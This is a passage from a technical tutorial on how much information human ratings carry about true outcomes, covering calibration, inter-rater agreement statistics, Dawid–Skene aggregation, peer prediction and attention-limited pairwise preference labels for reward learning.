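All these formulas assume independent items, but ratings usually come in clusters. A thousand labels may come from only 20 raters, or cover ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and each rater tends to repeat the same mistakes. When items come in groups of m, clustering multiplies the variance of an average by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 answers give an average about as precise as 357 independent ones would. An interval based on n = 1,000 would be too narrow, and the bias correction would usually be too small.

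Resampling whole clusters, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this. The analyst draws 100 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers and labels for each prompt drawn, and recalculates the information. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the estimate would vary with different prompts. If new raters will give future labels, the analyst should also draw raters with replacement. However, the five raters in the data are too few to estimate reliably how a new one would perform.

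Resampling also adds the plug-in bias a second time. The original estimate is too high by the bias, and the resampled estimates are too high by about twice the bias on average. The analyst can estimate the bias as the gap between the resampled average and the original estimate, then subtract it once from the original estimate and twice from each resampled estimate.

If several raters labeled the same answer, a permutation test must give all their labels for that answer the same shuffled outcome. Shuffling outcomes only among answers to the same prompt tests whether raters can tell good answers from bad ones, rather than easy prompts from hard ones.

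### Calibrating a five-point scale

A rating of 4 out of 5 gets a fixed meaning as a probability only when someone compares it with outcomes. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that 70% of the programs given a 70% chance of working do work. Suppose a form describes its five scores as chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% that a program works, and a team then runs 1,000 rated programs. The results form a reliability table, which compares each stated chance with the share of programs that worked.

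| Score | Stated chance | Programs | Working | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 3 | 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 5 | 90% | 150 | 120 | 80% |

The raters are overconfident in both directions. Programs with a score of 1 work more often than stated, and those with a 4 or a 5 work less often. The smallest group has 100 programs and a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 10-point gaps.

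Recalibration replaces each stated chance with the observed rate, so a score of 5 now means an 80% chance. The scores still carry 0.10 bits about the outcome, because the same programs remain in the same five groups. But merging groups can lose information. For example, if the team turned 4 and 5 into "approve" and the rest into "reject", the information would fall to 0.06 bits.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, advise fitting the new probabilities on items that were not used to build the forecasts, since reusing them can make calibration look better than it is. A recalibrated scale also depends on the base rate. If 90% of programs worked, a score of 1 would mean a 69% chance that a program works and a score of 5 a 97% chance, assuming that working programs and failing programs each kept the same mix of scores as before.

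Averaging calibrated probabilities does not generally produce a calibrated result. Suppose a program has a 67% chance of working when one programmer approves it. When two such programmers approve a program and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts is still 67%, but 80% of those programs work.

### Information as a gain in forecasting score

The logarithmic score links calibration to mutual information. A forecaster who gave probability q to what happened receives a loss of −log₂ q bits, so confident mistakes produce large losses. After recalibration, a score of 5 is a forecast of 80%. Its loss is 0.32 bits if the program works and 2.32 bits if it fails, while a forecast of the 50% base rate has a loss of 1 bit either way. The 80% forecast does better than the base rate by 0.68 bits four times out of five and worse by 1.32 bits once out of five, for an average gain of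 0.28 bits.

The general result takes three lines:

average loss from the base rate = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) = H(Y)

average loss from calibrated forecasts = −Σ p(l,y) log₂ p(y|l) = H(Y|L)

average gain = H(Y) − H(Y|L) = I(Y;L)

In the example, the average gains for scores 1 to 5 are 0.28, 0.12, 0, 0.03 and 0.28 bits. Their average, weighted by the number of programs with each score, is 0.10 bits, which is the mutual information. The original stated chances would have gained 0.08 bits, which is 0.02 less, because they were overconfident.

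Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derives a more general split:

average loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty is the loss from always forecasting the base rate. Resolution measures how far the observed rates for the different labels lie from the base rate. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities lie from the observed rates, so a large value is bad, despite the name. The split holds for any strictly proper score, meaning one whose expected loss is lowest only when forecasters state their true belief. The Brier score is another such score. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. The five-point scale gives these values with its original stated chances.

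| | Logarithmic score (bits) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| Resolution | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| Reliability | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Average loss | 0.92 | 0.222 |

For the logarithmic score, resolution is the mutual information. Recalibration can reduce the reliability term to zero but does not change resolution. Bröcker also points out that raw scores may rank forecasters misleadingly, because one forecaster's good calibration can outweigh another's better information. A fair comparison of how much two raters know therefore requires recalibrating both first.

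Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an extreme case, with two equally common groups in which the outcome occurs 90% and 10% of the time. Forecasting the 50% base rate for everyone is perfectly calibrated but discards the 0.53 bits of information about the outcome that knowing the group would provide. Recalibration can't restore this information, because every case gets the same forecast. Similarly, if a rater gives every program a 3, the team can't learn anything about the programs' outcomes by recalibrating the ratings.

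### Written comments and other rich labels

A table works badly for written comments because almost every comment is unique. If each comment occurs once, it appears to determine its outcome, and the plug-in estimate equals the full entropy of the outcome even for meaningless text. Because a label's information is linked to how much it helps forecasting, one can instead train a model to predict the outcome from the comment and measure how much it improves on the base rate for items left out of training.

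Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define what such a model can extract. They choose a family V of prediction rules, such as all linear models or all versions of a particular neural network. With the label L as the input and the outcome Y as the target, their definition becomes

I_V(L → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|L)

Here H_V(Y|L) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any rule in V can achieve given the label, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible rule, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

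The main example is encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original in Shannon's sense, but a model that cannot decrypt it can use almost none. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. A doctor's note full of local abbreviations is a milder case. Spelling out the abbreviations may help a model predict which patients will need treatment, even though it adds no facts.

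Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the definition into a practical method. They fine-tuned one model on the inputs and another on empty text, which can learn only the base rates, then compared the two on held-out items. They also defined a value for each item. For a label l and outcome y it is

PVI(l → y) = log₂ g′(y|l) − log₂ g(y|∅)

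where g′ is the model that sees the label and g is the one that does not. If the base rate is 50% and the comment leads the model to forecast an 80% chance of success, the pointwise value is 0.68 bits when the program works and −1.32 bits when it fails. The average over held-out items is the estimate of usable information.

Here the human label must be the input and the independently checked outcome the target. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead used a text, such as a pair of sentences, as the input and the human label as the target, so a high value meant that a model could easily predict the annotators' labels. Labels that are consistently wrong could still score highly on that measure.

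Pointwise values can help find errors. In a dataset of sentences labeled for grammatical correctness, Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabeled examples among those with the lowest values. When the method is applied to comments and outcomes, a very negative value means the comment pointed strongly toward the wrong outcome. Either the rater was mistaken, the model misread the comment, or someone recorded the outcome incorrectly, and reading the case may show which.

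The training and test data should have no prompts in common. Otherwise, the model can learn which prompts are easy, and that information will seem to come from the comments, making the estimate too high. Overtraining makes the estimate too low. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models for ten passes through the data, estimated usable information on the test set was lowest after the tenth pass, but accuracy had fallen only slightly, because the models started assigning lower probabilities to correct answers long before they began to choose wrong ones.

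Held-out estimates tend to be too low, because a model trained on limited data predicts less well than the best rule in its family. For a simple table and a large sample, the expected error is about the same size as the plug-in bias but has the opposite sign, with n now the number of training items. An estimate can therefore be negative, even though usable information is never below zero.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, tried a method that takes less compute because it skips fine-tuning. They prompted a language model with a few worked examples, once with the inputs included and once with them left blank, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct answer. When they changed the examples, the new pointwise values had an average correlation of 0.55 with the old ones, and the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of comparisons.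 Average values did not differ significantly between sets of examples, which is partly why Lu and colleagues call the estimates stable. Because individual values can change a lot even when the averages are similar, the method is better suited to comparing groups than to judging a single comment.

If a reviewer's comment quotes the faulty line of code, a capable model may recognize the bug from the quotation whether or not the reviewer did. The estimate then includes information that was already in the program as if it came from the reviewer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which in this case would compare a model given the program and the comment with one given only the program.

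### What a sample can certify

Some amounts of information are too large to confirm from a realistic sample. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit for any method that produces a lower bound with 99% confidence whatever the true distribution is. With at least 96% probability, the method's bound from N ≥ 50 independent samples will be no higher than 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is about 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

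The proof compares two distributions that cannot be distinguished from a sample of size N. The first has a vast number of rare values. The second replaces them with a smaller set, whose size is proportional to N², so that a sample of N is still unlikely to contain any value twice. The entropy of the second distribution is at most about 2 ln N nats plus a constant. Since mutual information cannot exceed entropy, a bound that is valid for every distribution must stay below that level on samples from either one.

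The theorem matters when both variables can carry many bits of information. McAllester and Stratos estimated that pairs of related news articles share about 120 bits. By their formula, certifying that much would take around 10¹⁷ pairs. They got their estimate by subtracting one model's average loss from another's, which guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound. The same method gave −2.4 bits for shuffled articles, which should share no information.

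A yes/no outcome has at most one bit of entropy, so this limit doesn't prevent us from measuring an ordinary label's information, but precision is a greater problem. McAllester and Stratos also give a margin of error for a fixed model's average logarithmic loss that holds for any distribution. If the model's probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, 1,000 test items give a 95% margin of 0.29 bits, more than twice the programmer's information. Reducing the margin to 0.05 bits would take about 33,000 items. The earlier interval for the programmer was about eight times narrower because it relied on a normal approximation, which is usually reasonable for a small table with plenty of items in each cell.

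Neural estimators are designed to measure information between high-dimensional variables, such as a long comment and a detailed incident report. Many of them train a network to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones. InfoNCE, a common version, trains the network to pick the true partner from a batch. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is seven bits for a batch of 128.

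*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of estimator on data with known mutual information and found that none was best in every case. Networks trained to recognize real pairs worked with as few as 500 samples when the information was low but failed when it was high. Estimators based on generative models did better at high values but tended to overestimate on small samples. In low dimensions, older methods based on distances between neighboring points were more accurate than the pair-recognizing networks and needed less computing.

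Whether the estimate succeeds also depends on how simple the relationship between the paired data is. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, recovered a true value of four bits from only 256 pairs of 500-dimensional data, because ten hidden variables produced the whole relationship. When they used 500 hidden variables, around 100,000 pairs were not enough. Nobody knows in advance whether a set of comments and incident reports is more like the first case or the second.

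To detect bias, they check how the estimate changes with sample size. They split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate the information in each part. An error inversely proportional to sample size grows linearly with the number of parts, so they can extend the line back to an unlimited sample. If the points do not form a line, they recommend reporting that the estimation failed. The same check works for a table of scores and outcomes. With a five-point scale and 1,000 programs, the expected plug-in bias is 0.003 bits for the full sample and 0.029 bits for each tenth of it, so an estimate that rises steadily as the parts get smaller suggests bias.

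## Why agreement between raters does not show that they are right

Raters can agree and still be wrong, for example when they all trust tidy-looking code. Teams often measure agreement anyway and treat a high figure as a sign of quality, because a second label is much easier to get than an outcome. The estimates so far need an outcome for every sampled item, and many teams have no outcomes.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

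Percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way, is partly due to chance, since two people who each approve half of all programs at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. C is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept their own overall approval rate but the two sets of labels were unrelated. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when A equals C, and negative when A is below C.

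Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe an example in which two examiners checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each was suitable for breeding. Both answered yes for 52 dogs and no for one, and they disagreed about seven. One examiner answered yes for 58 dogs in total and the other for 53.

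1. The observed agreement is 53/60 = 0.883.
2. The chance agreement is (58/60 × 53/60) + (2/60 × 7/60) = 0.858.
3. Kappa is (0.883 − 0.858) / (1 − 0.858) = 0.18.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but calculates chance agreement from the pooled labels of all raters. Here 111 of the 120 labels are yes, so chance agreement is 0.861 and alpha is 0.16. Alpha also works with more than two raters, with missing labels and with ordered scales, where a 4 and a 5 count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

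The examiners agreed 88% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the 53 agreements to 27 yes and 26 no, and left the seven disagreements alone, kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest also reporting agreement for each answer separately. In the real data, the other examiner matched 94% of the yes answers but only 22% of the no answers, so the low kappa did reflect poor agreement on the rarer answer.

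*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives a kappa of −0.05 for two raters who are each 90% accurate when 95% of items belong to one category, but it uses the raters' accuracy as their agreement rate. If their errors are independent, the raters agree on 82% of items and kappa is 0.25, compared with 0.64 when the two categories are equally common. The information in each label also falls, from 0.53 to 0.12 bits, so the drop in kappa partly reflects a real loss of information. But because kappa changes with the base rate even when accuracy doesn't, it can't be used to compare the skill of raters who judged items with different base rates.

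### Two groups of raters

Suppose half of all programs work, and two groups of programmers judge them.

The raters in Group A look only at whether the code is tidy. Tidiness matches the outcome 70% of the time, because 70% of working programs are tidy and 70% of failing programs are untidy. Each rater judges tidiness correctly 95% of the time, and the raters' errors are independent. Two raters give the same label if both judge tidiness correctly (0.95² = 0.9025) or both misjudge it (0.05² = 0.0025), so they agree on 90.5% of programs. A label is right if tidiness matches the outcome and the rater judges it correctly (0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665), or if tidiness doesn't match the outcome and the rater misjudges it (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015), so 68% of labels are right.

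The raters in Group B each trace through the code in their own way. Each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of programs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy of one rater | 68% | 75% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 70% | 84% |
| Accuracy of a majority of eleven | 70% | 97% |
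| Information in one label | 0.10 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Information in eleven labels | 0.12 bits | 0.86 bits |

On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.81 is rated "almost perfect" and 0.25 "fair". A manager who chose between the groups by kappa would hire Group A and get less accurate labels. Hiring more Group A raters wouldn't help, because extra labels would only show more clearly whether the code is tidy. The labels depend on the outcome only through that cue, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot carry more than the cue's 0.12 bits about the outcome.

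Both groups are simplified. Real raters tend to share some errors even when they work separately, because some items are hard for everyone. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of texts in which raters tended to miss the same hard-to-identify names.

### What agreement does establish

When two raters disagree about a yes/no fact, one of them must be wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least half the disagreement rate, which limits Group B's average accuracy to 81%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a tighter limit, which holds if one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. For raters of equal accuracy, this limit is the square root of their agreement rate, or 79% for Group B and 95% for Group A. Group A's true accuracy is 27 points below its limit, so high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, although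 low agreement rules it out for the average rater.

The attenuation bound is a similar result for correlations. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, trace it to Charles Spearman in 1904. We can write the label as L = S + e, where S is the average label an item would get from many such raters and e is the error of one rating. The recorded outcome is likewise Y = T + u. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from its stable part, S or T. For the label, this is Var(S)/Var(L), which equals the correlation between two ratings of the same items if their errors are independent.

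If the errors e and u are unrelated to each other and to S and T, they average out of the covariance but still add to the variances:

Cov(L,Y) = Cov(S,T)

corr(L,Y) = Cov(S,T) / √(Var(L) Var(Y)) = corr(S,T) × √(reliability of L × reliability of Y)

Since corr(S,T) cannot exceed 1,

corr(L,Y) ≤ √(reliability of L × reliability of Y)

The label's reliability equals kappa when the yes/no outcome is balanced and recorded perfectly, and raters err equally in both directions. Group B's reliability is 0.25, so its labels' correlation with the outcome can be at most √0.25 = 0.5, which is also their actual correlation. Group A's limit is √0.81 = 0.9, but its actual correlation is 0.36. Its raters are consistent about S, the tidiness of the code, and the formula holds even if S is unrelated to whether the code works.

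The bound can fail if the label and the recorded outcome share an error, for example if the doctor who records whether a patient needed urgent care has already seen the triage label. Saccenti and colleagues model this by adding the same error term to both measurements. Suppose half the variance of each measurement comes from this shared error and half from its stable part, and the two stable parts have a correlation of 0.5. The bound is then 0.5, but the observed correlation is 0.75. Checking the bound on real data therefore requires outcomes recorded by someone who had not seen the labels.

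Researchers also use the formula in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities to correct for noise. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* does this for measurements of gene activity in yeast. For Group A, the correction raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.4, which is the correlation between tidiness and the outcome. This estimates the correlation that an unlimited number of such raters could reach, but it does not remove the error they share.

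### Why a group or a model can outperform its raters

The attenuation bound applies to one label at a time. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of k labels with reliability r has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The average of eleven Group B raters' labels has a reliability of 0.79, which raises the limit on the correlation with the outcome from 0.5 to 0.89. Low agreement between individual raters therefore does not rule out an accurate panel.

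Agreement of only 62.5% between two raters does not rule out an accurate model either. A model that learned from Group B's labels to judge every program correctly would match a single rater 75% of the time, which is more often than two raters match each other. Agreement between raters is therefore not the highest score a model can reach. Treating the labels as the truth would also be a mistake, because a perfect model would then be counted as wrong on about a quarter of programs.

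Xu and colleagues use this gap to certify that a model is better than the average rater. They calculate an upper limit on the raters' accuracy from their agreement, and use the model's match rate with the raters' combined label as a lower limit on the model's accuracy. The model passes if its lower limit exceeds the raters' upper limit by more than chance would explain. By this test, several models for judging the sentiment of a text, or whether one sentence follows from another, were probably already better than the average rater.

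The lower limit also assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. A model that has learned to detect tidy code breaks this assumption. It matches the majority of eleven Group A raters almost every time, so the method would certify an accuracy of nearly 100%, when the model's true accuracy is 70%.

### The Dawid–Skene model

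Several methods are meant to estimate how accurate raters are from their labels alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the best known one for patient records, where the true answer to a question may never be available. The model treats each rater j as a noisy channel that gives label l with probability θ_j(k,l) when the truth is k, and each possible truth k has a base rate π_k. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label people's engagement in video clips, describes the usual iterative procedure for fitting the model.

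1. Guess the true answer for each item from its labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and estimate the base rates and each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(truth = k | labels) ∝ π_k × θ_1(k,l₁) × θ_2(k,l₂) × …

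Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which 20% of items belong to category 1 and 80% to category 2. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two use label 1 for 75% and 65% of true category 1 items, but also for 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The third rater correctly labels 90% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items. The two products are

category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

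category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

The chance that the item belongs to category 1 is therefore only 11%, although two of the three raters chose it.

Multiplying the raters' probabilities is valid only if their errors are independent once the truth is known, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. It is also what makes it possible to estimate accuracy without outcomes. For a balanced yes/no outcome and raters who err equally in both directions, let a = 2 × accuracy − 1. If errors are independent, the correlation between the labels of raters 1 and 2 is r₁₂ = a₁a₂. Three raters provide three such correlations, so

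a₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

In Group B every correlation is 0.25, which gives a = 0.5 and the correct accuracy of 75%. In Group A every correlation is 0.81, which gives a = 0.9 and an accuracy of 95%. That is how accurately the raters report tidiness, but their accuracy about whether programs work is 27 points lower. If three Group A raters all approve a program, its chance of working is 99.99% under the model, but the true chance is 70%.

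*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same failure among AI models that judge whether claims are true. The Dawid–Skene error rates give an estimated ceiling on how often two models accept the same false claim. The rate measured with known answers can exceed that ceiling because the method may treat agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

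Passonneau and Carpenter's results show that the model can assign high probabilities to labels even where agreement is low. Online workers chose the dictionary sense of 45 words in context, with about 1,000 sentences per word and up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained annotators had an alpha below 0.5 on 20 of these words. Yet for 42 of the 45, the model gave at least 80% of the sentences a label with a probability above 0.99. Each final label cost $0.33 instead of $0.70. These results are good evidence that a dataset with low agreement can still be useful, but weaker evidence that the labels are 99% accurate, because the probabilities depend on the independence assumption and there was no separate answer key.

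### Peer prediction

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. It is meant to encourage careful, honest labels when nobody can check the answers. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes setting each rater's payment to the mutual information between their reports and a randomly chosen peer's, estimated over many similar questions.

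The argument for honesty uses the data-processing inequality. A rater forms a private judgment and turns it into a report. If the report depends on the peer's report only through that judgment, then distorting the judgment cannot increase the information the two reports share. A rater who gives random or constant answers earns nothing. A rater who reverses every label earns as much as an honest one, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this is unavoidable for schemes that use no prior information about how judgments are distributed.

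Labels from two Group A raters share 0.55 bits of information with each other, but each label carries only 0.10 bits about the outcome. For Group B, the corresponding figures are 0.05 and 0.19 bits. The scheme would therefore pay Group A about twelve times as much for less accurate work.

Suppose every programmer rating the code can either trace through it or glance at its layout. If the others all trace the code, a rater scores 0.05 bits by doing the same and about 0.02 by following the layout. If the others all follow the layout, a rater scores 0.55 bits by joining them and 0.02 by tracing the code. When everyone does the honest work of tracing, no rater gains by switching alone, but all of them would score far higher, with less effort, if they switched to the layout together.

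Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove a general version of this problem. Students who grade each other's essays can easily see the length and the grammatical mistakes. If a payment scheme uses only the raters' reports and has no prior knowledge of how their signals are distributed, then in some situations everyone earns more by coordinating on an easy-to-see signal like these. They suggest having a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, check a random sample. Students earn more for matching the trusted grade when there is one, and a fixed amount otherwise. This needed fewer trusted grades than combining the checks with any applicable peer-prediction scheme that they knew of.

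Kong and Schoenebeck also have a partial remedy, which uses conditional mutual information, according to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020). Two Group A raters share no information once tidiness is known, so a payment based on what they share beyond tidiness would be zero. But whoever designs the payment has to identify the cue first.

Tests with real people have had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which online workers quickly learned to coordinate on untruthful answers that paid better, while people with no incentive to be truthful gave more honest reports. The game had many rounds and honesty took no effort, so it is weak evidence about whether payments can make people work harder. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that schemes designed for yes/no judgments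 can also fail when raters' real judgments are a matter of degree, because a rater close to the borderline may gain by giving the other answer.

### Rater equivalence

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) expresses a classifier's performance as a number of raters. It scores the classifier, and panels of one or more raters, by how well they predict another rater's label. The classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that scores higher. In one illustration, the panel's score crosses the classifier's at 1.96 raters, so the classifier is better than one rater and slightly worse than two.

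The table shows how often each judge would match one more rater from each group, assuming that Group B's mistakes are unrelated to tidiness.

| Judge | True accuracy | Match with a Group A rater | Match with a Group B rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater from the same group | 68% (A), 75% (B) | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Majority of eleven from the same group | 70% (A), 97% (B) | 95% | 73% |
| Classifier that detects tidy code | 70% | 95% | 60% |
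| Classifier that is always right | 100% | 68% | 75% |

With Group B, the scores rank the judges correctly. With Group A, no panel of any size can outscore the classifier that detects tidy code, and the perfect classifier scores worse than a single rater. We can treat rater equivalence as a measure of accuracy only if we assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the raters' errors once the truth is known.

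Resnick and colleagues point out that a classifier that matches 90%-accurate labels 90% of the time could be right on all items, or on only 80% of them if it repeats all the raters' mistakes and is wrong wherever it disagrees with them. They advise scoring against real outcomes, such as biopsy results for suspected tumors, on any items that have them.

### When agreement is part of validity

Rater equivalence is better justified when the target is a shared norm or taste, such as whether a platform's users find a joke offensive. The outcome is then the proportion of the community that holds a given view, so agreement within a representative sample estimates that proportion directly.

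Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a classifier for such tasks against one rater at a time and then averaging. Suppose 60% of people find each of a set of jokes offensive. A classifier that marks them all as offensive scores about 60% this way, but close to 100% against the majority vote of a large panel, because the majority vote leaves out the 40% who disagree.

They extend the argument to some questions of fact. A hospital may face more legal trouble for missing a tumor that 90% of radiologists would have spotted than for missing one that only 60% would have. Agreement then helps measure how serious an error is for the hospital, though the patient is harmed equally in both cases.

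This defense works only if the raters represent the people whose views matter and the label is meant to measure those views. Group A's labels would be excellent evidence of what programmers consider tidy, but it is a mistake to use them as evidence that the code works.

### What annotation teams do

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and, in late 2025, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects in North America. Most of those who had managed projects tried to reach high agreement, though several acknowledged that agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. They felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data. One contrasted what reviewers accept with "what we actually all should be doing".

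Trying to increase agreement can change what a team measures. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and decided to label longer passages, partly so that raters would agree more. If a lawyer repeated a remark three times in a passage, it now counted only once, although the interviewee thought the repetition would affect listeners.

Low agreement can also lead managers to blame raters unfairly. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers rejected large numbers of labels and refused to pay for them, when the instructions or the items were probably the cause of the disagreement. Harvey and colleagues recommend finding out why raters disagree before acting, for example by asking the same person to label an item again later. Few of the interviewees had done this, and one doubted that anyone ever had.

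Four of the ten compared labels with "gold" labels, usually from experts, and eight checked a sample to see whether the labels seemed right. Either check could miss Group A's error if the experts or the reviewers also trust tidy code. Two interviewees thought labels could count as valid if a team could use them to build an accurate predictive model. That is a good test if the model predicts an outcome, but a model trained to predict Group A's labels could reach 95% accuracy by learning to recognize tidy code.

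## What limited attention does to pairwise preference labels

The Group A programmers all notice the same misleading cue, but raters can also go wrong by noticing too little. If two programs look alike and only one crashes on large files, most raters will miss the difference and their choices will split almost evenly. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns choices into scores, then gives the two programs nearly equal scores.

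Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes this problem with a small change to the formula for a choice. The log odds of choosing answer A over answer B, meaning the logarithm of P(A)/P(B), become

log odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default η is a pull toward one answer from something else, such as its format or its position on the screen. With η = 0 and β = 1 for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

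The form comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of getting the information it requires. If each unit of information takes effort κ, the best strategy produces log odds of this form, with β = 1/κ. That result holds for one given state of the evidence, so Xing presents the formula as motivated by the theory, not derived from it. Δ is a difference in value to someone, so it measures the outcome only if what that person values is whether the program works.

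### Close answers and hidden differences

Suppose 55% of raters prefer program A to program B, which gives log odds of 0.2. Each row below would produce that result.

| What is going on | Δ | β | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programs are almost equally good | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but raters rarely notice why | 4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Raters notice nothing and slightly favor the program on the left | any | 0 | 0.2 |
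| A is worse, but raters like its layout | −1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The first comparison is hard because the programs are close, and the second because the difference is hidden. More votes would make the 55% more precise but wouldn't help anyone choose between the rows. Xing proves in general that, for any proposed values and attention levels, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because the choices still fit any values that rank each pair as the majority did.

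Training a larger reward model on the same choices does not remove this ambiguity. Resolving it requires other evidence, such as pairs whose values someone already knows. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal the part of η that comes from position, but not the part that comes from layout.

### How quickly the information disappears

If β and η are both zero, every choice is a coin toss. The label then has a full bit of entropy but carries no information about Δ. For small β, Xing derives

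I(Δ; label) ≈ ½ σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) β² Var(Δ) nats

so halving the attention leaves about a quarter of the information. A strong default reduces it further, because σ(η)(1 − σ(η)) is largest when η = 0.

The table below is for the case where one program is better by 2 points, either is equally likely to be the better one, and there is no default. The last column shows how many independent raters are needed for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time.

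| Attention β | Chance of choosing the better program | Bits per label | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.47 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.16 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.04 | about 43 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.007 | about 270 |

No cleverer method can avoid this growth. To tell whether Δ is +δ or −δ with an error rate of at most α, Xing shows that any test needs at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

labels. For the last row this gives 81, so majority voting is within a factor of four of the limit. As β approaches zero the requirement grows without end, and no fixed number of labels is enough for every comparison. At low attention, a rater who takes three times as long per pair and doubles β is therefore a bargain, because each of those labels is worth about four of the others.

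The table's results depend heavily on its assumption of no default. In the last row, βΔ is 0.2. If a more attractive layout shifts the log odds by 0.3 toward the worse program, the log odds of choosing the better one fall to −0.1, and a large enough panel will almost certainly pick the worse program.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Equally low attention to every pair shrinks all the scores by the same factor without changing the ranking, but attention that varies from pair to pair can change the ranking, even with unlimited votes and no defaults. In Xing's example, three answers, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The version below uses log odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2, and 100 votes per pair.

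| Pair | True difference | Attention β | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88 |

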